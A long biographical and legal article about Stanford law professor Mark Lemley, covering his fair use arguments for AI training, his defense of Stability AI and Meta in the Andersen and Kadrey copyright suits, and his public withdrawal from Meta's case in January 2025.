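# Mark Lemley's defense of AI companies in copyright suits and his break with Meta

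## Lemley's two careers and his view of AI training, 2021 to 2026

Mark A. Lemley is an American law professor and litigator who works mainly on intellectual property. He holds the William H. Neukom chair at Stanford Law School and directs its Program in Law, Science and Technology. From 2023 he also defended developers of generative AI against artists and authors who accuse them of infringing copyright. His clients included Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Meta. In January 2025 he publicly dropped Meta as a client over its political turn, but said it should win its case. He was writing about the main legal question in these suits before they began: whether a developer may copy protected works to train a model.

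### A professor with a law practice

Lemley has taught and practiced law at the same time for about thirty years. According to his June 2026 résumé, he taught at the University of Texas from 1994 and at Berkeley from 2000, and has held his Stanford chair since 2004. Throughout, he also worked at a law firm, first Fish & Richardson until 2001, then Keker & Van Nest until 2009, then Durie Tangri in San Francisco, where he was a partner until 2022. He says he has litigated more than 100 cases and argued 32 times in the federal appeals courts. Google appears among the clients of both Keker & Van Nest and Durie Tangri, and Durie Tangri also worked for Amazon, Twitter and Facebook, so Meta was not a new kind of client for him.

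In *Copyright Law and Generative AI*, its announcement of a public lecture by Lemley on October 14, 2026, the University of Auckland credits him with 11 books and 226 articles and calls him the most-cited intellectual property scholar in the world.

In 2023 he joined Lex Lumina, an intellectual property firm built largely around law professors. The Auckland announcement lists him as a "partner", but his résumé lists him as "counsel", as does Knibbs in *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’*, an interview with Lemley that WIRED published in January 2025. The résumé is the better evidence because it is his own description, and "counsel" fits his statement to Knibbs that he had "a full-time job teaching rather than practicing law".

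Lemley has very probably left the firm. His résumé dates the post "2023 - 2026" and lists it outside his current employment, whereas posts he still holds run to "present". *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), which he wrote with the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, also notes that he was not working for any clients as of July 2026. Only the Auckland announcement suggests that he is still at the firm, and its text may be an older biography. It is unclear when or why he left.

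### What training copies and what fair use excuses

During training, an AI model adjusts its internal numbers by processing large amounts of text or images. The developer first has to copy those works into a dataset. Nearly all of them are under copyright, because U.S. law automatically protects original writing, drawings and photographs once someone creates them. Copying without permission can infringe even if nobody outside the company sees the copy, and good faith is no defense. Damages can reach $150,000 per registered work, regardless of the owner's actual loss, so a dataset of millions of works could in theory expose a company to claims in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

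The developers' defense is fair use, the US rule that some copying without permission is lawful, judged case by case on four statutory factors. Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, a Stanford paper with Lemley among its six authors, list them:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the original work (copying a factual work is easier to excuse than copying a creative one);
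- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The standard example is Google Books. Google scanned whole books without permission and used the scans to let people search for a passage and see a snippet of it. The courts held this fair because people could not use the service as a substitute for reading the book.

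A trained model's output, the text or images it produces for users, needs a separate analysis. Training copies every work in the dataset, but an output infringes only if it is too similar to a particular protected work, so a developer can win on training and still lose over a single output. Lemley and Cooper also ask whether the trained model is itself a copy of the works that users can extract from it, a question US courts had not yet faced. They expect courts to say yes only where extracting the work is straightforward.

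### The case for lawful training, and its limits

Lemley's basic argument comes from *Fair Learning* (2021), which he wrote with the legal scholar Bryan Casey before ChatGPT existed. The argument starts from a limit on copyright. Copyright covers expression, such as the wording of a paragraph or the composition of a photograph, but leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use.

People get at the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect by reading or looking at it, which copyright owners have no right to control. A computer can't do either without copying the whole work. If that copy is illegal, the owner of the expression also controls the facts, at least when the reader is a machine. Lemley and Casey's main example is a photograph of a stop sign. The developer of a self-driving car needs the photograph because it shows a stop sign, and has no use for the photographer's choices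 of light and angle, which are what copyright protects. Lemley and Casey make the same point about text. A language system can learn from a paragraph how people normally put words together, without anyone wanting that author's particular phrasing.

From this they conclude that courts should presume the first factor favors the copier if the purpose of the copying is to learn the unprotected parts of a work. The second and third factors should not defeat that presumption, since machines should be free to learn from fiction too and have to take in whole works. The fourth factor should outweigh the presumption only where the use "directly interferes with the plaintiff's core market". A partial precedent was *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), where a game publisher copied Sega's code to learn how to make games run on Sega's console. The appeals court excused the copying because it was the only way to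 reach the code's functional parts.

They also make the practical argument that a training set can have millions of owners, and no developer could find and pay them all. They say a ban would therefore leave the owners unpaid and the system unbuilt, or leave the field to companies like Google and Facebook that already hold the data for other reasons. This argument has weakened since. Legal.io, in *AI Initiative Speaker Series*, summarizes a 2026 talk at Stanford in which Lemley acknowledged that AI companies now sign licensing deals with publishers, and that these deals could make fair use harder to argue for later companies. He still doubted that licensing could work for the open internet, where even a large pool of money might mean tiny payments per creator.

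*Fair Learning*, from 2021, supports the stop-sign detector firmly but the image generator only with reservations. Its argument is weaker for systems close to those that artists and authors later sued over. Lemley and Casey discuss MuseNet, an OpenAI program that composed music in the manner of known artists. A developer who trains on songs to generate songs does want the expression, and the results compete with the originals. Lemley and Casey thought the learning might still be fair, as it is for a person who learns literature by reciting poems. But they called the case closer, and a system built to write a new Taylor Swift-style song struck them as "more substitutive than transformative".

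Henderson and colleagues start from generative systems and are even more cautious, writing that "fair use is not guaranteed". In one test they gave ChatGPT only an author and a title, and within two exchanges it produced the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* They think a court would be unlikely to find fair use if a phone assistant read the whole book aloud to children at bedtime, though reading only a couple of paragraphs would be much closer to what Google Books does. A website that sells machine-written stories about Yoda also runs some risk, even if no sentence matches a Star Wars script, because copyright can protect characters. They propose a largely technical remedy, in which developers build filters that catch borrowed characters and storylines as well as matching words.

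On the fourth factor, they say the harm to the market "must be from infringement, not merely from competition". This position matters for the later suits, and it is narrower than Lemley and Casey's concern in 2021 about output that competes with the songs a model was trained on.

Lemley's third paper, *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), is mostly about AI output. Copyright has rewarded expression and left ideas free, which made sense while expression took effort. Generative AI can produce expression with little effort, and US law gives no copyright in work that a machine produced alone. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Traditional Copyright Law*, an episode of the podcast AI lab TL;DR about the paper, Lemley warned that game companies might be shocked to find others free to copy their AI-generated backgrounds. The paper matters indirectly for training because it makes the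 distinction between idea and expression, on which *Fair Learning* depends, harder to maintain.

### A new character, then Mickey Mouse

Suppose a company trains an image model on thousands of cartoons, including a few hundred of Mickey Mouse. A user asks for a new character, such as a badger who drives a tram. The model has learned from the whole collection how cartoonists draw snouts, hats and motion lines, and it produces a badger that matches none of the originals. In Lemley's view, the training copies were fair use and the badger doesn't infringe any copyright. A cartoonist may lose a commission as a result, but copyright doesn't give cartoonists the right to stop new work merely because it competes with theirs.

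If the user asks for Mickey Mouse instead, the picture resembles one particular character, and the argument about learning unprotected patterns no longer helps. US copyright has expired on the versions of Mickey published from 1928 to 1930, but not on later ones. Lemley considers this request risky. He told Knibbs that plaintiffs' arguments are strongest when an output is substantially similar to a particular work in the training data. He said this usually happens by accident or through poor safeguards, but may be unavoidable with Mickey because it is hard to remove every trace of him from a dataset. Blocking the name does not solve the problem either. In the Stanford talk, Lemley pointed out that a model that blocks requests for Mario may still draw something very like him when a user asks for a cartoon Italian plumber.

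A request for the tram-driving badger "in the style of" a living cartoonist falls somewhere between the two. Copyright doesn't protect style as such. Lemley described this as the current law in the 2026 talk, but he expected pressure to change it if machines cheaply replace an artist's commissions. In 2021 he and Casey had used imitation of a pop star's style as their example of where fair use should get "much tougher". The two statements can be reconciled, because the 2021 one concerns the purpose of training and the 2026 one concerns the resulting picture, but Lemley's emphasis has moved in the developers' favor.

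Lemley sees more legal risk in AI search than in training. Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches particular documents in response to a question and the model writes its answer from them. A model trained on millions of articles usually draws on all of them loosely, but a search tool that fetches one *New York Times* story may well repeat its text, so the reader has no need to visit the newspaper. Lemley told Knibbs that this looks like a substitute that could harm the *Times*, which hurts the developer on the fourth fair use factor, though he said it could still be fair use.

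Lemley also told Knibbs that most of the suits then pending were not about outputs of the Mickey Mouse kind. He named one exception, the music publishers' case against the AI company Anthropic, whose earlier models had reproduced song lyrics. He said that calling these systems "plagiarism machines" was technically wrong because they do not paste together stored pieces. He expected large content owners such as the *Times* to settle and sell licenses, and AI companies to fight the class actions and try to win on summary judgment, in which a judge decides a claim without trial because no material fact is in real dispute. Summary judgment is quicker and cheaper than a trial, and it avoids a jury, which might dislike AI companies and decide that copying a work is simply wrong.

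### The reply from other copyright scholars

In April 2025, ten legal academics attacked the comparison with human learning in a brief to the court hearing the authors' suit against Meta. Atkinson, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors*, argue that people learn from everything they read, but no court has ever treated that as an excuse for copying a book without permission. (An amicus brief is filed by someone who is not a party, to inform or persuade the court.) Someone who makes an unauthorized copy of a bookkeeping textbook and learns from it is liable for the copy, but does not owe the author a share of a bookkeeper's salary. The professors add that human authors have paid, directly or indirectly, for most of what they learned from. In their view, Meta was asking for a privilege that human beings do not have.

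They also deny that training takes only unprotected material, because expression is the choice of words and their order, and a language model has to learn this to write well. They read *Sega* as covering only copying that uncovers how software functions. They also contrast language models with a book search engine, which would work just as well if the scanned books contained random letters. Developers of language models filter such text out because they need examples of how people actually write.

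The point about payment seems to me the harder one for Lemley, though it is narrower than it first looks.

The objection about payment is harder for Lemley to answer. He and Casey can explain why a machine needs to make a copy where a human reader does not, and they would extend the same freedom to people, such as scientists who photocopy journal articles for the data. That justifies making an extra copy for learning, but not getting the first copy free. The objection is much weaker when a company bought the books than when it downloaded them from a pirate site. In the Stanford talk, Lemley called a similar distinction potentially dangerous because a developer who collects text from the open web often cannot know whether each site had the right to post it.

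*Fair Learning* had already partly conceded the point about expression in its MuseNet example. The remaining dispute is whether a text generator is more like MuseNet or the stop-sign detector.

### His position in October 2026

Legal.io reports that by 2026 Lemley thought the training suits seriously threatened AI companies but would probably fail under current fair use law. He worried about the theory of market dilution, which holds that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if the output copies no work. He thought this theory would give copyright owners control over new works that take none of their expression. On October 29, 2026, Sag noted in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that a New York judge was still considering whether training on books and news articles is fair use.

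According to the university's announcement of the Auckland lecture that month, more than one hundred suits were pending, and their outcome would determine "whether AI models are legal at all", how developers train them, and what becomes of copyright in creative work. The answers would depend on unsettled law and on how generative systems actually behave, which the university said we know surprisingly little about.

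## Defending Stability AI and Meta in court, 2023 to 2026

Stability AI and Meta, Lemley's two best-known AI clients, faced similar accusations in the same federal trial court, the Northern District of California, but the Meta case has moved much faster. Visual artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023, and the judge will not hear summary judgment motions before September 2027. Book authors filed *Kadrey v. Meta* in July 2023. In June 2025, after Lemley had left the case, they lost on the main question, whether training on their books was fair use.

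### The artists' claim that the model is a copy

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt for themselves and a proposed class of copyright owners whose work the companies had used in training. Stability had released Stable Diffusion five months earlier. DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work, offered a generator that ran on Stable Diffusion. The artists said Midjourney had trained its product on the same data.

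The artists' simplest claim was that Stability had copied more than five billion images from the internet without a license. They also claimed, more ambitiously, that training stores compressed copies of the images inside the model, which builds its output from them. On that theory, the model is itself an infringing copy, any company that distributes it is distributing the artists' work, and every picture it makes derives from theirs. In support, they quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, who had said that Stable Diffusion compressed the knowledge of over 100 terabytes of images. The suit also included claims about the removal of copyright notices and the use of artists' names in prompts.

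Stability set out its answer in a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2023), which both sides filed that September and Lemley signed for the company. The statement is the best evidence of what he argued in the case, although he shared Stability's defense with the firm Fried Frank, and either could have drafted the text. Cooley, representing Midjourney, and Latham & Watkins, representing DeviantArt, took no substantive part in it.

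Stability described training as follows. One component turns the words of a caption into numbers. Another learns how the parts of images usually fit together, for example that skies tend to be blue and above the ground and cats tend to have pointy ears. To make a picture, the model starts from random visual noise and changes it step by step until it fits the user's prompt. The finished model consists of up to billions of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. According to Stability, neither contains a copy or other record of any particular training image.

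Stability argued that infringement requires substantial similarity between two works, and noted that the artists had conceded in their complaint that no output was likely to closely match a training image. It said their claim therefore amounted to accusing an art student of breaking the law by looking at hundreds of paintings before making a new one.

This resembles the argument of *Fair Learning* and has the same weakness, because an art student does not first copy the paintings. The statement about the weights was also more categorical than Lemley's 2026 paper with Cooper, under which a model can sometimes count as a copy.

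### What Judge Orrick dismissed, and what he let through a year later

At a hearing in July 2023, Judge William Orrick told the parties he was "inclined to dismiss almost everything", and on October 30 he did. Ball, Lalla and colleagues describe the ruling in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* as the first federal ruling on whether such claims could get past the complaint. Orrick kept only the claim that Stability had infringed copyright by copying images for training. Whether that copying was unlawful depended on facts that nobody had yet established.

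The judge dismissed the copyright claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt because the artists had not explained what they meant by compressed copies. Their complaint did not make clear whether the model contained compressed image files or instructions that could reconstruct the images. He also rejected the claim that every output infringes, largely because the artists had conceded that outputs were unlikely to closely match any specific training image. He dismissed the claims over the use of their names because they had not identified any advertisement that used those names. He allowed the artists to amend all of these claims.

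Stability had got most of the suit dismissed, but the surviving claim had the most money at stake. Orrick had also left open the theory that a model can be a copy, and had asked the artists to explain it better.

The artists amended their complaint in November 2023, adding more plaintiffs, including the illustrator Grzegorz Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI. They tied their works to the LAION datasets, large collections of image links and captions that developers used for training, and alleged that the resulting models could produce images that imitated or reproduced those works. They also accused the companies of induced infringement, alleging that they distributed models they knew enabled copying.

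On August 12, 2024, Orrick let the claims of direct and induced copyright infringement proceed, according to a summary of the order by Midpage, a legal research service. He dismissed the claim about copyright notices because the artists had not alleged any output identical to an original, and he also dismissed their contract and unjust enrichment claims. He let their claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, proceed on the theory that users might think the artists had endorsed the product.

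Orrick wrote that whether the case was about direct or induced infringement "depends on how Stable Diffusion works" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case*, 2024). The order allowed the artists to demand evidence and try to prove that the model contains their pictures. It did not establish that it does, because a judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

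At a hearing in May 2024, one of the defense lawyers warned that hundreds of thousands of similar suits would follow, according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. Lemley made a comparable point in a press interview excerpted on Stanford Law School's website, saying that an unfavorable early judgment "can bring all development in the industry to a screeching halt".

### Andersen in late 2026

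Since then the parties have mostly fought over evidence. In July 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, barred the artists' expert, a professor, from seeing the companies' source code and other confidential material. The companies said the professor's own software was designed to sabotage their products. In a further *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) from January, the artists told Orrick how difficult it was to find a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify in the professor's place. They also complained that Stability had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files, without an index. Stability replied that this was how it kept the data.

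Judge Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice this year. In February he moved it from November 2026 to February 2027. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) noted that this put the oldest of these cases last in line for a fair use ruling. On September 28 he moved the hearing again, to September 29, 2027, over Stability's opposition. The new date also covers class certification. There is no trial date, and Orrick does not expect to allow further delays, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks these suits. Copyright claims remain against all four defendants, and the trademark claims remain only against Midjourney.

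Lemley was still one of Stability's lawyers in January 2026, when a filing listed him with six lawyers from Morrison & Foerster, one of whom signed it. Fried Frank was no longer listed. Latham still represented DeviantArt, Midjourney's lead lawyer had moved from Cooley to Cleary Gottlieb, and Runway had hired Keker, Van Nest & Peters, Lemley's former firm. Lemley had no clients by July, so he has almost certainly stopped working on the case, but it is unclear whether he has formally withdrawn.

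### Kadrey before the fair use ruling

The first plaintiffs in the Meta case included the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, and others, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, joined later. The plaintiffs said Meta had copied their books without permission to train LLaMA, its family of language models, and that the models and their output also infringed. On November 20, 2023, three weeks after Orrick's first order, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim except the one about copying for training. Meta had not asked him to dismiss that claim, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026) points out, so it had evidently decided to argue fair use on a full factual record.

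Those facts turned out to include piracy, because Meta had obtained books from shadow libraries, websites such as LibGen and Anna's Archive that offer millions of pirated books and articles. By January 2025 the authors were also alleging that Meta had downloaded LibGen files through BitTorrent, a system in which users download a file in pieces from one another. A user's computer normally uploads pieces to others while it downloads, and continuing to share the file afterwards is called "seeding". If the authors were right, Meta had also helped distribute pirated books.

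On January 13, 2025, Chhabria let the plaintiffs add claims about this and ordered Meta to give testimony on seeding. Meta had objected that the claims came too late, but he disagreed, partly because an earlier reference to the subject had suggested that Meta was not using BitTorrent, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026).

More details about Meta's torrenting emerged after Lemley left. In the Kadrey parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in June, the plaintiffs said Meta had disclosed that one former employee torrented at least 40 terabytes from LibGen. That employee had earlier testified that he did not recall downloading it. Another employee refused an assignment to torrent Anna's Archive in early 2024 and complained to his manager that re-uploading copyrighted material was "not very legal". Meta disputes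 how the plaintiffs characterize these documents but accepts that it torrented their works without authorization.

Lemley's contribution to Kadrey is much harder to identify than his work for Stability. He was one of Meta's lawyers until January 2025, but no particular argument in the case can reliably be credited to him. The parties briefed summary judgment after he left. The lawyers listed for Meta in June 2026 were from Cooley, Cleary Gottlieb and Dunn Isaacson Rhee.

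### Why Meta won, and only against 13 authors

On June 25, 2025, Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Meta's use was highly transformative because training had a very different purpose from reading the books. Because the first fair use factor favored Meta so strongly, the authors suing Meta needed a decisive win on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Their two main theories of harm both failed.

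The plaintiffs argued that LLaMA could reproduce their books. In tests, it had produced no more than about 50 words of any of them, even with prompts designed to extract the text, and Chhabria thought that too little to matter. The plaintiffs also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. He considered this circular, because authors lose such fees only if the law already entitles them to charge for training, which was the question he had to decide.

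Chhabria thought a third theory, market dilution, was much stronger. Suppose a model trained on romance novels lets people produce thousands of new romances a week. None repeats a sentence from an existing book, but readers have limited time and money, so human novelists sell fewer copies. Chhabria held that this loss could count as market harm under the fourth factor, and he expected that it would often decide cases against AI developers. Dilution would probably matter less for a famous novelist with loyal readers than for an unknown one, or for the writers of routine magazine articles.

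The authors had barely argued the point and had no evidence for it. To prove it, they would have needed to show how AI-written books were affecting, or would probably affect, sales of books like theirs. They would also have needed to show how much of that effect came from copying, since a developer barred from using their novels might still use other text to build a model that writes competent romances. Meta had introduced evidence that LLaMA had not hurt sales, and the authors had none to rebut it. Chhabria therefore had to rule for Meta, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

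The result covers only the 13 authors because the court had not certified a class. Defendants usually prefer to wait for certification before seeking a ruling on the merits, since a win then binds the whole class. Meta chose not to wait and, as the authors' lawyers later pointed out, accepted the risk that other copyright owners would sue with better evidence. By June 2026, other owners had four related suits before the same court, and publishers led by Elsevier had filed a proposed class action in New York that included claims about training.

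It is uncertain whether anyone can prove dilution. A September 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025) discusses the fear that nobody will write a gardening book or a romance if a machine can produce one on request. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, said this had not happened so far and that courts would need to test it empirically. That seems right, and requiring such evidence favors plaintiffs with good sales data in genres where AI-written books are already common.

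### How the ruling compares with Lemley's theory

Chhabria accepted a good deal of what Lemley had argued since 2021. He treated training as transformative, did not hold the copying of whole books against Meta, and denied that authors have a right to be paid for training as such. But he did not rely on the main argument in *Fair Learning*, that a machine copies a work to reach the parts that copyright leaves free. Meta had argued that it used the books for their functional elements. Chhabria answered that a language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. The law professors had made a similar argument in their amicus brief, and it makes a text generator look more like MuseNet than the stop-sign detector.

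The disagreement is sharper on the fourth factor. Chhabria's dilution theory contradicts the 2023 claim by Lemley and his co-authors that only infringement counts as market harm. It is closer to Lemley and Casey's 2021 worry about music generators.

Lemley had more support on this point from Judge William Alsup, who had ruled two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by authors. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* contrasts the two decisions. Alsup held that competition from non-infringing AI output is not the kind of harm copyright law recognizes. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison to teaching children to write overlooked the scale of a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

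Alsup examined Anthropic's collection of pirated books separately from its training and refused to excuse it. Chhabria did a single analysis because all of Meta's downloads "had the ultimate purpose of LLM training", as quoted in Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models Is Fair Use* (2025). Lemley has since warned against making fair use depend on whether the source was lawful, so on piracy Chhabria, rather than Alsup, is closer to his view, though neither judge accepted his whole position.

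### File sharing and the failed request to appeal

Chhabria did not decide in 2025 whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books through BitTorrent, because the evidence was incomplete. The case is now about that question. The authors suing Meta say it infringed directly by uploading their books to other users, and indirectly by helping those users and the pirate sites to infringe. Chhabria let them expand these claims in March 2026, although he called their reason for not doing so sooner a "lame excuse". According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta IP Judge Bashes Boies Schiller, But Lets Authors Amend Suit* (2026), he also wrote that their lawyers seemed too intent on "bashing Meta" to represent their clients properly.

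Meta argues that fair use also covers the uploading. It says BitTorrent was a more efficient and reliable way to get the files, and for Anna's Archive the only way to get them in bulk, so any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a lawful purpose. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reports that plaintiffs in three related suits tried to test this claim by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had torrented such data, but a magistrate judge refused the request. Meta's argument would extend the 2025 ruling a long way, from downloading books for training to giving strangers free copies to read.

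On June 8, 2026, the authors asked for permission to appeal part of the 2025 decision before the case ended. They wanted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to decide whether downloading books from a shadow library can be fair use because the company later trains AI on them. As Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) notes, they did not challenge the ruling on market dilution. They would have had trouble doing so with so little evidence in the record. Meta opposed the request.

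Chhabria denied the motion on July 8. In the order, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he called the issue difficult and conceded that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases before long and preferred to send the appeals court all the questions together as a "tidy package". The authors can still appeal later. The wider question remains open. Even the Third Circuit, when it ruled against ROSS Intelligence in September 2026, stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

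The plaintiffs are still getting more evidence. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved obtaining the relevant shadow-library data or using BitTorrent to get it. He also ordered Meta to explain where it got nine terabytes of such data that have since been deleted. The deletion took place around July 13, 2023, the month the authors sued, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Plaintiffs in the related suits requested these orders, but Chhabria has ruled that the Kadrey authors get the evidence from those suits too. Under the schedule in the June filing, their summary judgment brief on file sharing is due on December 11, 2026, with a hearing on February 25, 2027.

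## The withdrawal from Meta's defense in January 2025

Lemley stopped representing Meta on January 13, 2025, and said his reasons had nothing to do with copyright. In the days before, Meta had announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, relax its rules on hateful conduct and close its diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The new rules let users call gay and trans people "mentally ill". On Joe Rogan's podcast, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also called for more "masculine energy" in corporate culture. FindLaw, a legal information site, counts a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inauguration fund as part of the same political shift.

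### From a social media post to an interview with WIRED

Lemley announced his withdrawal on LinkedIn and in four posts on Bluesky. According to The Irish Times' *Time to unfriend?* (2025), the first three Bluesky posts could have come from any unhappy user. He wrote that he had struggled with how to respond to Zuckerberg and Facebook's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness". He would stay on Facebook because he valued his friends there, but he would deactivate his account on Threads, Meta's competitor to Twitter, and stop buying things from ads on Facebook or Instagram. In the fourth post he wrote, "I have fired Meta as a client." He still thought Meta was "on the right side" of the copyright dispute and hoped it would win, but he could not "in good conscience" remain its lawyer.

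He soon repeated that Meta should win, telling the news site SFGate that it still had "outstanding counsel" and would prevail without him (Del Rey, 2025, *Zuckerberg lawyer skewers his 'toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness'*). On January 15 Law.com published a statement giving more specific reasons for his withdrawal. ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client* reports that he accused Zuckerberg of taking "a series of steps" over the previous week to encourage disinformation and hate speech, to target LGBTQ people on the site and inside the company, and to promote a culture of toxic masculinity.

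Lemley gave his fullest explanation in the interview with Knibbs that WIRED published on January 23. He said he was troubled by the direction of the country and by how willingly people in the tech industry were going along with it. He cited Zuckerberg's endorsement of Trump, the cuts to protections for LGBTQ people and the end of the diversity programs, which he likened to the path Elon Musk had taken a couple of years earlier. Lemley said that Zuckerberg was free to do as he liked, but that a company that associates its brand with "moves towards fascism" should face consequences. He had no list of other people he would refuse to represent.

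He also told Knibbs that he had gone public to explain his decision and to make clear that it did not reflect anything in the case. Many people were not in a position to speak up, he said, so those who were had more reason to do it. He called the response "overwhelmingly positive", apart from some trolls.

Before she saw Lemley's posts, Knibbs had wondered whether he left because the case was going badly. On the day he left, Judge Chhabria let the plaintiffs add claims about Meta's use of pirated books, and a case tracker from the law firm McKool Smith, *Kadrey et al. v. Meta*, described the company that month as "on the ropes". Lemley's later conduct mostly supports his own account. He went on defending Stability AI on a similar theory for at least another year, and he has not retracted his view that Meta should win. He may also have been privately uncomfortable about the piracy, but there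 is no evidence of it.

By April, Lemley had one regret about the "neo-Nazi" allegation, according to Vanity Fair's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former AI Lawyer for Meta* (2025), but he remained outspoken. By then he was also suing DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and he spoke of "the country's dramatic slide into fascism".

He sounded more isolated in Wired's *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong* (2025), a September essay based partly on a July meeting with him. He said he had always enjoyed working in a largely apolitical field, where his values had seemed to match those of the companies that hired him. Powerful people had congratulated him only in private, and half a year after he fired Meta, very few had done anything similar. He had even thought about where else he might get citizenship.

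### Who left the case

News reports differ on whether Lemley or his whole firm withdrew. Techdirt's *Celebrated Lawyer ‘Fires’ Meta As A Client Over Zuck’s ‘Neo-Nazi Madness’* cites the court docket, which recorded Lemley's withdrawal as Meta's attorney on January 13. Legal Futures' *Lawyer “fires” Meta as client over “descent into Neo-Nazi madness”* says the firm, Lex Lumina, withdrew that week.

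Lemley and his firm, Lex Lumina, probably both withdrew from Meta's defense. When Lex Lumina (2023) announced that it had asked the court to dismiss most of the authors' suit, Lemley was the only one of its lawyers it named on the filing, alongside co-counsel at Cooley. In a motion dated January 13, 2025 and filed the next day, Meta (2025) listed lawyers only from Cooley and Cleary Gottlieb. So Lemley seems to have been the firm's only lawyer on the case. His colleagues treated the decision to leave as theirs too. Rhett Millsaps, the managing partner, said "Money can't buy everyone" and that the firm was proud not to sell out its values.

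Meta doesn't seem to have responded publicly. Del Rey's newspaper, *The Independent*, asked the company for comment and reported no reply. Lemley told Knibbs that he had never spoken to Zuckerberg and that he probably should not discuss any internal conversations about his leaving.

### Dropping a client over its politics

Lawyers argued about the episode for weeks, and often failed to separate his decision to leave from his decision to say why. His decision to leave is easier to defend. Rule 1.16 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, lets a lawyer withdraw for any reason if this does no material harm to the client's interests. It also lets a lawyer withdraw, even if this does some harm, when the client "insists upon taking action that the lawyer considers repugnant".

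Leinbach (2025), in *The Noisy Moral Exit*, an analysis for the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics, argues that the repugnant action need not be related to the case, because neither the rule nor the official comment on it contains such a limit. On that reading, a copyright lawyer may withdraw over a client's content moderation.

Lemley is bound by California's Rule 1.16 rather than the Model Rules, because the federal court in San Francisco applies the state's rule to the lawyers who appear before it. California's rule is narrower. It has no clause about repugnant conduct and does not generally let a lawyer leave whenever doing so would not harm the client. It allows withdrawal if the client knowingly and freely agrees, if the client's conduct makes it unreasonably difficult to do the work effectively, or if the lawyer believes in good faith that the court would find some other good cause.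 The lawyer must also take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable prejudice to the client, for example by giving it time to hire someone else.

Meta's agreement would therefore have been the simplest ground for withdrawal. Whether Meta agreed is not public, though it seems unlikely that the company would have insisted he stay. Without agreement, Lemley would have needed to show good cause. Leinbach thinks a court would readily see that a lawyer with basic moral objections to a client serves that client badly. That is plausible, but Lemley insisted that Meta was right, so he apparently could have gone on arguing the case with conviction, which weakens the argument a little.

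The federal court's local rules also require a lawyer withdrawing from a pending case to give written notice to the client and the other parties, and to remain in the case until the judge allows the withdrawal. The main purpose is to stop lawyers from leaving clients without adequate counsel. This was unlikely to happen to Meta, which still had two large firms on the case and five months before the fair use ruling.

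*Ethics Verdict*, a hostile post on the blog Ethics Alarms, concedes that the withdrawal broke no written rule but objects to what such withdrawals would do to the profession. The Model Rules say that representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's political or moral views. The post argues that if lawyers start to drop clients whose views they dislike, the public will reasonably conclude that they endorse the views of the clients they keep, and unpopular people will have trouble finding a lawyer.

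According to Ethics Alarms, dropping a client after accepting the case is even worse. It gives the example of Paul Clement, who resigned from his law firm in 2011 rather than give up a case. Under pressure from another client, the firm had stopped defending the Defense of Marriage Act, the federal law against recognizing same-sex marriages. Clement's resignation letter cited Griffin Bell, a former judge and attorney general, who held that a lawyer has a duty to continue with a case once he has taken it on. Prominent lawyers of both parties praised Clement.

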